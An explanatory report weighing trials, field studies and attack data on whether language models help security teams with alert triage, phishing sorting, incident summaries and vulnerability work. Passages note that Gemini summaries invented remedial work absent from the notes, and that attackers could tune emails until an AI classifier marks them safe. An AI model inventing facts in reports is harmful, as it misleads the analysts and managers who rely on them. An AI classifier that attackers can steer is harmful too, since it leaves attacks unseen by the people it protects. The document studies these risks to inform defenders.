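# Do language models improve defensive cybersecurity? The evidence from trials, field reports and attack data

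## What do security teams do, and what would count as an improvement?

Defensive cybersecurity means keeping attackers out of computer systems, detecting those who get in, and limiting the damage. A security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them, does much of this work. Much of the rest is finding and fixing vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are now used for both. Some only answer an analyst's questions, while others run as agents, which use tools and take several steps towards a goal with little human direction. It is fairly easy to measure whether these products make the work faster, but much harder to find out whether they make anyone safer.

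### An alert's path through a SOC

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed a break-in from the records of a supercomputing centre in Illinois. At 3:42 a.m. on 10 November 2021, an attacker found a misconfigured database on one of the centre's servers. Two minutes later the attacker downloaded three files to the server, then used the server to scan outside machines and guess passwords. The centre's network monitor raised about 1,100 alerts, 1,069 of them for a single burst of login attempts.

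Software does nearly all of the detection. Sensors write logs, rules search the logs for suspicious patterns, and each match raises an alert in a central system that analysts can search (a SIEM, for "security information and event management"). The Illinois SOC, with nine staff, received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them related to successful attacks. Roughly half were benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. At least another 27% came from failed attacks.

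The next task is triage, which means deciding which alerts are real threats and which the team can close. Junior "tier 1" analysts usually do it. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe the routine at a university SOC where two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts. The analyst first checks an outside address against threat-intelligence services, then searches the SIEM to find which internal machine contacted it. A third tool matches the machine's temporary network address to a hardware identity, and a fourth links the hardware to a person. Each lookup needs the result of the one before, so analysts spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and only a small part of it judging alerts.

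The analyst then closes the alert or escalates it. Wrongly closing an alert is a much worse mistake than needlessly escalating one. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may never get a second look, so an attack can continue unnoticed. A needless escalation only takes up some of a senior colleague's time, though enough of them will overwhelm the team.

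Senior analysts investigate the alerts that remain to work out what the attacker touched. They may then disconnect machines, change users' privileges, delete malicious files and install patches, according to *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024). In Illinois, the analysts blocked traffic to and from the server, confirmed the malicious download and shut off access to the database. On 23 December, six weeks later, they were still restoring a copy of the server for forensic work. Investigations at that SOC took 53 days on average.

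A model can help at each of these points. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) divides this help into filtering alerts before a person sees them, ranking the queue, grouping related alerts into one incident, and helping analysts read and write. Grouping would have turned those 1,069 login alerts into a single item. Help with reading and writing covers explaining a malicious script, turning a plain-English question into a log search, and drafting a report. Banstola and colleagues' agent performs the whole chain of triage lookups and drafts the write-up. It can read the SOC's systems but cannot change them, and a human closes the ticket.

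How much protection that human provides depends on automation bias, a person's tendency to accept a machine's verdict and miss its mistakes. Better triage, whether by a person or a model, also cannot catch an attack that triggers no alert. Yang and colleagues had both incident reports and network alerts for 11 successful attacks, and the alerts could not reveal four of them.

### The life of a vulnerability

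Fixing a software flaw takes more steps and involves more people. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates such cases, starts with a researcher who discovers a flaw and reports it to the software's vendor, or to a coordinator if necessary. The vendor checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against everything else in the queue. In an open-source project, a maintainer does this, often as a volunteer. Next the vendor develops and tests a patch, a software change that removes the flaw. The public learns of the flaw through an advisory, usually with a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Finally, whoever runs the software installs the patch, a step that CERT/CC's table of roles assigns only to the "deployer".

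Models can search code for flaws. They can also try to build an exploit, a working program or method that uses a flaw, which proves the flaw is real. They can weed out duplicate reports, draft a patch and test it. They can suggest which patches are most urgent to install, but someone still has to restart the machine. Models therefore help most in the early stages. Attackers could use the same help in those stages, since they need to find and exploit a flaw but don't need to repair it.

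The late stages can be slow even when everyone means well. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, distinguishes two delays. The term "patch gap" usually refers to the time between the release of a fix and its installation by the user. There is often an earlier "upstream patch gap", when a supplier has a fix but the companies that build on its code have not yet added it to their products. For instance, a fix for a chip's driver has to pass from the chip maker to the phone maker before the phone's owner can install it.

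Google's Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If the vendor releases a fix in that time, users get another 30 days to install it. Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced the affected vendor and product within about a week of each report, on a trial basis, so that companies downstream know to expect a fix. Big Sleep, Google's AI project for finding vulnerabilities, joined the trial. Project Zero's public list of these reports, *Reporting Transparency*, was still growing in November 2026.

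### Precision, recall and the base rate

Studies of triage mostly report three numbers. Recall is the share of truly malicious items that get flagged. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are malicious. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This is a kind of average that stays low if either number is low, so nobody can earn a good F1 by flagging everything.

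Suppose that employees report 1,000 suspicious emails and that 12% of them are malicious. That 12% is the base rate, the share of all items that are malicious before anyone looks at them. Give the pile to an analyst with 79% recall and 42% precision, the averages that Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, measured for people working without AI. Rounded to whole emails, the result looks like this:

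| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 caught | 25 missed | 120 |
| Harmless | 131 false alarms | 749 correctly closed | 880 |
| Total | 226 | 774 | 1,000 |

F1 is 0.55. The analyst judged 844 emails correctly, an accuracy of 84%. Someone who closed all 1,000 without reading them would have an accuracy of 88%, so accuracy alone is a poor measure for this kind of work.

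The example also overstates the analyst's precision. Bono measured the 42% figure on test queues in which a fifth of the emails were malicious. When a smaller share is malicious, precision falls even if the analyst's habits stay the same, because there are more harmless emails to flag by mistake. An analyst who flagged harmless emails at the rate those figures imply would raise about 240 false alarms in this pile, and precision would drop to about 28%.

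Real attacks are so rare among ordinary network alerts that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates this with a medical test that gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Yang and colleagues later found the same rate of one in 10,000 for alerts in Illinois. On a day with 100,000 alerts, a detector as accurate as Axelsson's test would catch about ten real attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

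People also get worse at spotting threats as threats become rare. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes earlier experiments on this, including one in which two groups trained on different sets of alarms and then took the same test. The group whose training alarms were 52% real caught more threats, with fewer false alarms, than the group whose training alarms were 12% real. A trial with an unusually high share of real threats may therefore overstate how well analysts perform at work, with or without AI.

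F1 also has a weakness, because it ignores how much more harm a missed attack can do than a false alarm. For filters that suppress alerts before anyone sees them, Ndichu and colleagues put the typical tolerance in working systems at under 2% of real threats lost. The analyst in the table misses 21%. Two systems with the same F1 can miss very different shares of attacks, so it helps to look at recall separately.

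### Work done and harm avoided

All the numbers so far measure output, meaning work done, such as alerts closed, threats flagged, flaws found and minutes saved. Outcome measures track harm avoided, through fewer or less costly breaches. Scott (2025) argues in *Counting the Costs*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, that governments should track harm directly and stop relying on figures such as the number of vulnerabilities discovered. Governments are a long way from doing so. When US government auditors criticised the national cybersecurity strategy for lacking outcome measures, the White House office in charge replied that the field did not have any.

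It can be hard to tell whether an output figure is good or bad news. Google observed 97 zero-days (vulnerabilities that attackers can use before a fix exists) in 2023, over 50% more than the year before. *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (Healey and Jain, 2025) points out that attackers may have become more productive, or defenders may have been patching old flaws so quickly that attackers had to use new ones, which would be a success. Better inputs also don't guarantee lower losses. The paper cites scans in which the share of applications free of the best-known web security flaws rose from 32% in 2020 to 52% in 2025, and separate data in which the median loss per incident had grown about fifteenfold since 2008. The two series cover different years and companies, so they don't prove that secure code is useless, but they do make it risky to infer lower losses from more secure code.

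The number of vulnerabilities a model finds can overstate how much it improves security. Suppose a model finds 1,000 flaws in widely used software, maintainers fix 300 of them, and half of all users install the fixes. Those users still run software with 700 known flaws. The other half gain nothing, and some of them may be less safe for a while, because attackers can study a published patch to learn what it repairs and then target machines that lack it. The benefit also depends on whether attackers would have found the same flaws, which nobody can observe. Triage has a milder version of this problem. Closing harmless alerts faster saves money, but it prevents a breach only if analysts spend the time they gain on something that matters.

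### What each kind of evidence can show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, which a model usually attempts alone. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and good for comparing systems. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded network activity and had agents close or escalate 1,247 alerts. With the same underlying model, F1 ranged from 0.37 to 0.96 depending on how the researchers organised its searching and checking, so the score reflects the whole system and not just the model. It also depends on the test set. Attacks caused 18% of these alerts, compared with 0.01% in Illinois, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules that never fired on harmless activity in the sample. Escalating only the alerts from those two rules would have scored 0.99. The researchers did not tell the agents this, but results on alerts that are so easy to separate are weak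 evidence of performance on messier ones.

Randomised trials assign people by chance to work with or without a tool, which makes them the best way to show that the tool caused a difference. But they are usually less realistic. Participants may get a short, tidy task, and a trial inside real organisations tends to cover only a few organisations.

Before-and-after studies compare a team's results on real work before and after it adopts a tool, ideally alongside similar teams that did not adopt it. Their main weakness is that teams choose for themselves whether to adopt. Bono and colleagues, who used this method on Microsoft's customers, warn that a company may buy the tool in the same year that it hires more analysts, and that the companies with the most to gain are the most likely to buy it. Smaller field studies have other weaknesses. Banstola and colleagues could observe what analysts did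 with the agent's reports, but their estimate of time saved relies on analysts' own accounts of how long the job took before.

Company reports, in which a developer describes what its own model achieved, are often the first and sometimes the only evidence on a new system. They seldom have a comparison group, and the company decides what to count. They deserve more trust when outsiders can check them, for instance when a claimed flaw appears in the CVE catalogue and the software's vendor has issued a patch.

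Attack statistics come closest to measuring outcomes but are the least useful for explaining them. They are incomplete, because victims underreport attacks and some break-ins go unnoticed, and even a clear trend has many possible causes. For example, ransomware gangs, who lock up a victim's data and demand payment, took in 35% less in 2024 while the number of victims stayed near record highs. The firm that tracked the payments credited police action and victims who refused to pay, and did not cite AI as a cause.

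Much of the evidence on AI in SOCs comes from companies that sell it, Microsoft above all. A sponsor can get a flattering result without cheating, because it picks the task and the comparison and can leave a disappointing study unpublished. Ndichu and colleagues therefore keep vendors' own trials separate from peer-reviewed field studies. Vendor studies are still worth using, because few others can observe more than 150 organisations at once, as Bono and colleagues could. They also acknowledged that their estimate would overstate the benefit for companies that had not adopted the tool. It seems reasonable to trust such studies more on the direction of an effect than on its size.

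Results also go out of date. Bono called the phishing trial a point-in-time measurement of a product not yet on general release, and expected it to improve. New models arrive every few months, so a published study often covers a model that users have already replaced. An old failure is therefore poor evidence that current models fail. Findings about people and institutions stay relevant longer, because a new model does not by itself make analysts more sceptical or get patches installed sooner.

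## Do models make analysts faster and more accurate in controlled trials?

In controlled trials so far, analysts with a language model have mostly worked faster than those without one, and they have also scored higher on most measures of quality. The size of the gain depends heavily on how the researchers defined accuracy and on whether a person still reviews everything.

Most of this evidence comes from four studies. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) tested an assistant that Microsoft built into its security console. *Beyond the Hype* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) tested an investigation agent from the vendor Dropzone AI. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Google's Gemini could write up incidents. Bono's phishing trial, the source of the unaided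 analyst in the earlier example, tested a Microsoft agent that sorts the suspicious emails employees report.

| Trial | People | Task | Comparison | Headline result | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | 147 professionals, 149 novices | Analyse, summarise and respond to two staged attacks | Same console without the assistant | Professionals 23% faster, 7% more accurate | Microsoft, on its own product |
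| Cloud Security Alliance | 148 analysts | Investigate two escalated alerts | Standard Amazon and Microsoft tools | 45–61% faster, 22–29% more accurate | Industry association, with the vendor's support |
| Kramer and colleagues | 18 Google analysts | Summarise 50 real incidents | Summaries by people alone | Raters preferred AI-assisted summaries in 77% of comparisons | Google, on its own model |
| Bono | 167 analysts | Sort 25 reported emails | Same kind of queue, no agent | Up to 6.5 times as many threats found per analyst minute | Microsoft, on its own product |

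### Microsoft's first Copilot trial

The Copilot trial tested an early version of the product in the winter of 2023–24, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Half the participants, chosen at random, had Copilot. All of them logged into a test copy of Microsoft's console that contained a ransomware attack and a fraud run from a hijacked mailbox. They answered multiple-choice questions about the attackers' scripts, the incident and the right response, and wrote a short summary.

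The professionals with Copilot scored 9.74 out of 15 on the questions, against 9.07 for those without. Nearly all of that gap came from the questions about scripts. On the other two sets of questions, the groups' scores differed by at most 0.02 points. Speed varied by task. Copilot users wrote summaries 46% faster but took 26% longer to choose a response. Edelman and colleagues suspected that loading time caused the delay, because Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open and the response task was short. To adjust these speed figures for accuracy, the team estimated how long the control group would have needed to match the Copilot group's accuracy, which assumes that unaided analysts could have been more accurate with more time.

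The improvement looked larger in the written summaries. Security experts listed 15 key facts, and a language model counted how many appeared in each summary. Professionals included an average of 6.95 with Copilot and 4.67 without it. But participants could paste in Copilot's own summary, and the team did not ask the grading model to check for unsupported claims, so invented details would not lower the score. The score may also be a poor measure of professional skill, since novices without Copilot included an average of 5.9 of the same facts, more than professionals without it.

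Novices gained more from Copilot, getting 35% more questions right. Microsoft's team warned that the tasks closely matched what Copilot could do, and that the professionals had to work without their usual tools. Both choices probably inflated the measured gains. Ndichu and colleagues class the trial as a vendor's evaluation of its own product, unblinded and not independently replicated. The novice results also depended on the method. *Selected Copilot Experiments* (Edelman, 2024) reports gains of 44% on the questions and 151% on the content of summaries, compared with 35% and 80% in the white paper. The white paper mentions changes to the data cleaning and the grading questions since an earlier draft.

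The finding that has held up best is that people overestimate how much time Copilot saves them. Novices using it believed it had saved them 38 minutes, but the control group took only 5 minutes longer. The true saving is hard to determine because some of the control group gave up and guessed. However, Edelman found the same pattern among office workers using another Copilot product, who reported saving 36 minutes when the experiment showed a saving of 12. Some field studies rely on analysts' own estimates of time saved, which are therefore likely to be much too high.

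Microsoft has since run similar trials with other IT staff. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, studied people who manage devices and sign-in problems. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, tested an agent for managing access rules with 162 identity administrators and found that it raised accuracy by 48% and cut the time taken by 43%. Several randomised trials have now found similar benefits, but Microsoft chose the tasks in most of them.

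### An outside test, and two kinds of accuracy

The Cloud Security Alliance's test, from the summer of 2025, is less tied to one firm. Each participant investigated two alerts that had already passed triage. One involved unauthorised access to files stored with Amazon, and the other involved a run of failed logins that suggested someone was trying stolen passwords. Participants with Dropzone's agent finished the first 45% faster and the second 61% faster. Cloud Security Alliance (2025) says in its press release that Dropzone, a corporate member, supported the project but had no influence over its content.

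The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because sources report different ones. The press release gives gains of 22% and 29%. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) cites figures from the report of 97% accuracy with the agent and 86% without it in the first scenario, and 85% and 81% in the second, which are relative gains of about 13% and 5%. The study may have scored two different things. Dropzone AI's page for *Beyond the Hype* describes the larger figures as gains in "identifying required actions", but elsewhere the company presents them as gains in the chance of reaching the correct conclusion. The speed result seems solid enough for these two tasks, but the accuracy gain could be anything from slight to substantial, depending on which measure matters to the reader.

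The same report covers fatigue and overconfidence, but its evidence on them is weaker. Completeness fell by 29% from the first investigation to the second in the manual group and by 16% in the assisted group. With only two investigations, the smaller drop could mean that the agent helps analysts resist fatigue, or just that it is better suited to failed logins. Both groups rated their confidence at about 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4. This doesn't show that participants avoided over-relying on the agent, as Virtualization Review inferred, because someone who accepts a wrong answer from a machine may feel just as sure as someone who worked out the right one.

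### Google's incident summaries

Kramer and colleagues used 50 real incidents from Google's own closed files. Twelve of their 18 analysts had more than ten years of experience. The task was narrow, since the analysts only had to read the investigation notes and write a few sentences for managers, auditors and lawyers.

Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote worse summaries than people when it worked alone. In 211 side-by-side comparisons, analysts preferred the human summary 61% of the time. They reported factual errors in 42% of the AI summaries, compared with 4% of the human ones, and missing details in 35% of the AI summaries. Some errors were small misattributions. Others were invented remedial work, such as a statement that a project's owner was improving security when the notes contained no such information. The AI summaries did worst on malware cases, where analysts preferred the human version 79%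 of the time.

The researchers then had analysts write some summaries from scratch and produce others by editing an AI draft. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing took 310, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with so few people. Analysts found at least one factual error in 59% of the drafts, and the median edit changed about a quarter of the text. They rated editing easier than writing from scratch for 48% of the drafts and harder for 17%.

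Two other analysts compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries and preferred the edited drafts in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%). This is the study's best result for AI, but some of the preference may reflect the extra care people take in a study. Analysts had written the originals on the job in 2022 and 2023, perhaps in a hurry, while participants edited the drafts in an experiment, with written instructions on what a good summary contains. A fairer comparison would have used the summaries that the same participants had just written from scratch, but the final judging did not include those.

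Google has since replaced this model several times, but one participant's objection would apply to any successor. While writing the summary, this analyst stepped back and checked that the investigation had followed every lead, and even a flawless draft would remove that check.

### Where the phishing agent's gain comes from

Microsoft's phishing agent gives each reported email a verdict and a short explanation. As Bono describes the product, the agent closes the emails it classifies as harmless, and analysts see only the rest.

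Bono drew 93 emails at random from those reported by Microsoft employees. Experts judged 11 malicious, and the agent's verdicts matched theirs on all 93. Because the agent had made no mistakes for the analysts to catch, Bono created some by reversing its verdict on an email and attaching the explanation from a similar email. For example, Bono gave a malicious email posing as Microsoft 365 the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message.

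Each analyst worked through 25 emails. Four were malicious and correctly labelled, and 19 were harmless and correctly labelled. One was a harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict (a planted false positive), and one was a malicious email with a false "not malicious" verdict (a planted false negative). There were three groups:

- The control group of 52 saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
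- The "aware" group of 56 saw the five flagged emails first, with the agent's verdicts and explanations. Bono told them that "malicious" verdicts were right about 80% of the time and "not malicious" ones about 95%.
- The "blind" group of 59 got the same ordering with no verdicts and no mention of AI.

Participants earned $15 to $85, depending on their speed and score. They received four points for each malicious email they correctly identified and one point for each harmless one.

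Everyone read all 25 emails, so nobody in the trial actually worked 6.5 times as productively. Bono calculated that figure by taking the aware group's results on flagged emails and assuming that the agent had closed the others. The calculation is essentially:

threats found per minute = (share of opened emails that are malicious × share of those the analyst confirms) / minutes per opened email

About one in every eight and a half emails in the 93-email corpus was malicious. Unaided analysts missed about a fifth of the malicious emails, so they found one threat for about every eleven emails they opened. With a perfect filter, analysts open only malicious emails. The aware group confirmed 88% of those, which is roughly nine times as many threats per email opened. They also spent longer on each flagged email, so the gain per minute was smaller, at 6.5 times.

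Bono repeated the calculation with a less accurate agent and with more malicious emails in the queue:

| Malicious share of emails | Agent's precision and recall | Threats found per minute, relative to control | Share of the gain from hiding "harmless" emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100% | 6.5 times | 83% |
| 12% | 80% | 5.0 times | 78% |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times | 87% |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times | 83% |

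The headline figure of 6.5 therefore applies to an agent that makes no errors. Eleven malicious emails are far too few to show that this agent makes none, because one that caught 80% of malicious emails would still catch all eleven about one time in twelve. Bono also reports that 80% precision and recall closely match Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples. For Microsoft's own mail, 5.0 is a more realistic estimate than 6.5, and it is still a big gain.

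The measure also doesn't account for the agent's recall. False alarms lower the score because analysts waste time on them, but a malicious email that the agent wrongly closes takes none of the analyst's time and is never counted. An agent could miss half of all attacks and keep the same score, as long as its "malicious" verdicts stayed as precise.

The last column of the table shows results from the blind group, which let Bono separate the effect of a shorter queue from the effect of the verdicts and explanations. In every scenario, the shorter queue accounts for at least about four fifths of the gain. Any equally accurate filter would deliver that part, even one that can't generate text. The aware group, which read the whole queue with the agent's help, took only 11% less time than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agent saves time mainly by reducing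 the number of emails analysts read, so its value depends on how well it judges emails on its own.

### Did protection suffer?

Bono's conclusion that the results "imply no protection costs" holds for a perfect agent but not for the more realistic one. Recall rose from 79% in the control group to 88% with the perfect agent. With the more realistic agent it was 70%, because the agent passes on 80% of the malicious emails and the analyst confirms 88% of those. In the earlier pile of 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, the unaided analyst caught 95. At 70% recall, the analyst and agent together would catch 84.

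Part of this fall arose because the aware group had fewer of the least experienced analysts, who did slightly better at this task. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates the fall at 4 points, with a p-value of 0.497. If the agent had no effect on recall, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time.

The trial was too small to establish whether recall stayed the same. The estimate and its p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from about 15 points worse to about 8 points better. Bono set out to test whether recall stayed within 3 points of the manual baseline, but the estimate lies outside that range and the interval extends far beyond it in both directions.

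The same figures suggest that the agent would need to catch roughly 85 to 90% of malicious emails for the pair to match the unaided analysts, depending on whether one adjusts for experience. Precision improved under every assumption, from 42% to at least 88%. With the realistic agent, F1 rose by 48% even though estimated recall fell, so a buyer who looked only at F1 would miss the drop in recall.

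### Did analysts rubber-stamp the verdicts?

Bono writes that the analysts did not simply approve the agent's "malicious" verdicts, and the evidence is mostly consistent with this. The aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group. In the aware group, 54% wrongly accepted the planted false positive, while 48% of the control group called the same kind of email malicious without seeing a verdict. However, each person saw only one such email, so the true increase could be 25 points rather than the 6 observed.

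However, analysts were much more likely to miss an attack when the agent had judged it "not malicious". The aware group missed 46% of the planted false negatives (about 26 of 56 people), compared with 17% for the control group (9 of 52). A difference this large is very unlikely to be chance.

Some of the difference might come from the order of the emails. The aware group always saw the planted false negative after the five flagged emails, when an analyst might have expected only harmless mail. The blind group saw the emails in the same order but without the verdicts, so its miss rate would separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts, but Bono does not report it.

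The analysts had good reason to defer to "not malicious" verdicts, which they knew were usually right. On the 19 correctly cleared emails, the aware group's accuracy was 21 percentage points higher than the control group's. That gave each person about four more correct answers, which added four points to their score, while the extra missed attacks took away about 1.2 points. For this queue, deferring does more harm than good only if a missed attack is worse than about 14 false alarms, and many security managers would say that it is.

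Bono concludes that there is little point in showing analysts the emails the agent judges "not malicious", since they mostly agree with those verdicts. But the aware group still caught 54% of the planted false negatives. If the agent misses 20 of every 100 malicious emails, analysts who read everything would recover about 11 of them, and total recall would be roughly 81%, close to what unaided analysts achieve. Closing those emails unread would lose the 11 but spare analysts almost nine tenths of the queue, which may well be worthwhile for an overloaded team.

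The planted errors may also differ from real ones, because Bono made them from emails that the agent had judged correctly. Emails that fool an agent may be harder for people too, in which case human review would recover fewer than 11.

### Automation bias beyond this trial

Researchers have studied automation bias for decades, first in fields such as aviation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two forms: errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem the machine did not flag. Bono's trial found clear evidence of errors of omission, but any bias toward errors of commission was too small to detect.

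*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online crowd workers or gave people unfamiliar tasks, and the bias was much weaker or absent when experts did realistic work. But Bono's participants were security analysts with money at stake, and their misses still rose from 17% to 46%. Expertise evidently doesn't remove the bias when an aid is usually right and speed counts towards pay.

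Medical evidence suggests that deferring to wrong AI advice limits gains in accuracy. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. They switched from a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and corrected their own mistake in 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

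*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a security study from Australia's national research agency, CSIRO, with no vendor behind it, reported more favourable results. It tested non-experts with and without a chatbot. With the chatbot, F1 rose from 0.81 to 0.84 among 34 people judging emails, and from 0.65 to 0.77 among 24 judging network traffic. The gain on network traffic is less certain, because everyone did the unaided part first and may have improved with practice. Across both tasks, the chatbot led people to correct a wrong answer 28 times and to abandon a right one 8 times. In another 14 cases people ignored good advice, so distrust of the tool can also lead to mistakes.

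In the email task, Tariq and colleagues found that definite wording from the chatbot, such as "This is a phishing email," raised the odds that people would follow its advice nearly fivefold. People followed confident advice even when it was wrong. The phishing agent's explanations are similarly definite. A sample from Bono's trial includes the facts that the sender was new and the domain's reputation unknown, but still classifies the email as harmless because the rest of the evidence looks legitimate.

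The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they already liked AI. Disputing an AI's "not malicious" verdict takes extra work, because the analyst must then start an investigation instead of closing the case. Using AI may also make analysts like it more, since 94% of the participants in the Cloud Security Alliance's test came away with a better opinion of it. Over-reliance was a central concern in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), which draws on interviews with 25 SOC staff.

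One known remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's advice. For the phishing agent, this would lose most of the time saved, since somebody would have to read every email again. Checking a sample, as Kramer and colleagues suggest for incident summaries, would take less time. A SOC could have analysts reread some of the closed emails without seeing the agent's verdict. The control group's much lower miss rate suggests that hiding the verdict would help.

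### Outside the laboratory

These participants worked through a few prepared tasks, with no other alerts to handle at the same time. Testing whether the time savings hold in a busy SOC requires studies of live customers, which Microsoft has also run.

None of the trials followed people for months, either. Most participants were new to the tool, and Bono told the aware group how often it was right. An analyst who has seen an agent make hundreds of correct calls in a row may check its work less than that group did, or may have learned which kinds of email it gets wrong. We can't tell from the trials which effect would be stronger.

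The attacks in these tests were also fixed in advance, whereas real attackers can vary an email until a version gets through, and then reuse it. Bono's calculation assumes the agent's recall stays at 80%, but recall could be far lower for a campaign built on wording that the agent reliably marks as safe. If the agent closes those emails without human review, analysts may not notice the pattern until someone reports the damage.

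None of the trials measured breaches, and trials of this size couldn't have. Serious breaches are so rare that a researcher would need to randomise a very large number of organisations, probably for years, to see a difference. Finding a threat in a test queue also matters much less if another control would have stopped it than if it would have led to a breach.

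## What happens when working security teams adopt the tools?

Teams that adopt language models seem to close incidents somewhat faster, and analysts use the models mainly to explain technical material and to write. It is much less clear whether these teams catch more attacks, because the main field studies did not count missed attacks.

### Microsoft's customers

Many Microsoft customers handle security incidents in its console, which records how long they take to close each one. In 2024, Bono and colleagues used these records to study companies that had started using Security Copilot, the assistant tested in Microsoft's first randomised trial. The data run from March to August of that year, so they also describe an early version of the product.

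Companies were not randomly assigned to use Copilot, so the researchers had to build a comparison group. They estimated each customer's probability of adopting it from characteristics such as industry, country and number of Microsoft security licences. They then matched each adopter with the non-adopter whose probability was closest. The resulting sample had 89 adopters, 88 non-adopters and about 95,500 incidents.

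The next step, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group's average time to resolve an incident changed. Before adoption, adopters took 58 minutes and the matched companies took 53. By the third month, the matched companies' average had barely changed, at 52 minutes. The adopters' time fell by an estimated 30% relative to that trend, which implies roughly 40 minutes per incident. If incidents had become easier for everyone, both groups would have sped up and the method would have found no effect.

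The estimate is fragile. Adopters were 3% slower in the first month and 13% faster in the second, and either difference could easily be due to chance. Only the figure for the third month onwards was statistically significant (p = 0.049). The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to about 51%.

Bono and colleagues suggest that teams needed time to learn the tool. That is plausible, but a change in which companies were measured could produce the same pattern. Companies that adopted in July or August could not reach their third month before the data ended, so the 30% comes only from earlier adopters, which may have been keener or better run. A further analysis of companies with many incidents compared each one with its own past and found a saving of 34%, which weakens the case that the changing sample explains the pattern.

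Differences in team quality could also bias the result. The matching used licences and industry, which reveal little about how good a team is. Difference-in-differences removes a constant gap in quality, but not a growing one. If well-run teams adopt first and were already improving faster than others, the method counts that faster improvement as an effect of Copilot, along with any gains from analysts hired at the same time.

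The study also measured only part of the job. It timed each incident from when an analyst opened it, which left out time spent waiting in the queue. An analyst who wrongly dismissed an attack in five minutes would have improved the average. The main analysis excluded incidents that took more than 12 hours. Investigations at the Illinois supercomputing centre took 53 days on average, so the 30% figure is probably weak evidence about serious break-ins.

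A second study, *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025), applied similar methods to four other measures, with as many as 378 adopters. It did not retest resolution time, so the evidence for that finding still comes only from the smaller sample from 2024.

| Measure | Main estimate for adopters | Range when the researchers varied the analysis | Were the alternative results significant (p < 0.05)? |
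|---|---|---|---|
| Time to resolve an incident (2024) | 30% shorter | 23–34% | A minority |
| Alerts per incident (2025) | 23% fewer | 13–30% | None |
| Chance that a closed incident is reopened (2025) | 68% lower | 19–74% | None |
| Time to classify a genuine data-loss alert (2025) | 18% shorter | 20–30% | One of three |
| Time to resolve a conflict between device policies (2025) | 54% shorter | 38–56% | All |

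The most robust time saving was in resolving conflicts between device policies, such as two rules that set different password requirements for the same laptop. This work is useful, but it is IT administration rather than attack detection. Data-loss alerts, which flag possible violations of rules about handling sensitive files, are closer to a SOC's work. For these alerts, the tools saved time only on genuine violations that people classified by hand, and false alarms took as long as before.

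Reopened incidents are the closest thing to a measure of accuracy, because an incident that has to be reopened was probably closed by mistake. The 68% fall in reopened incidents excludes organisations that reopened more than 80% of theirs. With those included, the fall is 19% and could be due to chance. Even a solid result would be hard to interpret, because a team reopens an incident only when something draws attention to it again. If an analyst closes a real attack and no further alert fires, the incident stays closed and looks like a correct decision.

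The drop in alerts per incident is ambiguous too. Bono and colleagues take it to mean that analysts stopped attacks earlier, but it could also mean that analysts closed incidents before the evidence had built up.

### What analysts ask a chatbot

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) describes how analysts used a model, which Microsoft's records don't show, but lacks Microsoft's data on when incidents closed. The study came from CSIRO and eSentire, a company that monitors other firms' networks. Between May 2023 and March 2024, 45 eSentire analysts who had volunteered for a pilot sent 3,090 usable queries to GPT-4. The model ran in a browser window with no connection to the internet or to the SOC's systems, so analysts had to paste in any material they wanted to discuss, and company rules barred confidential data.

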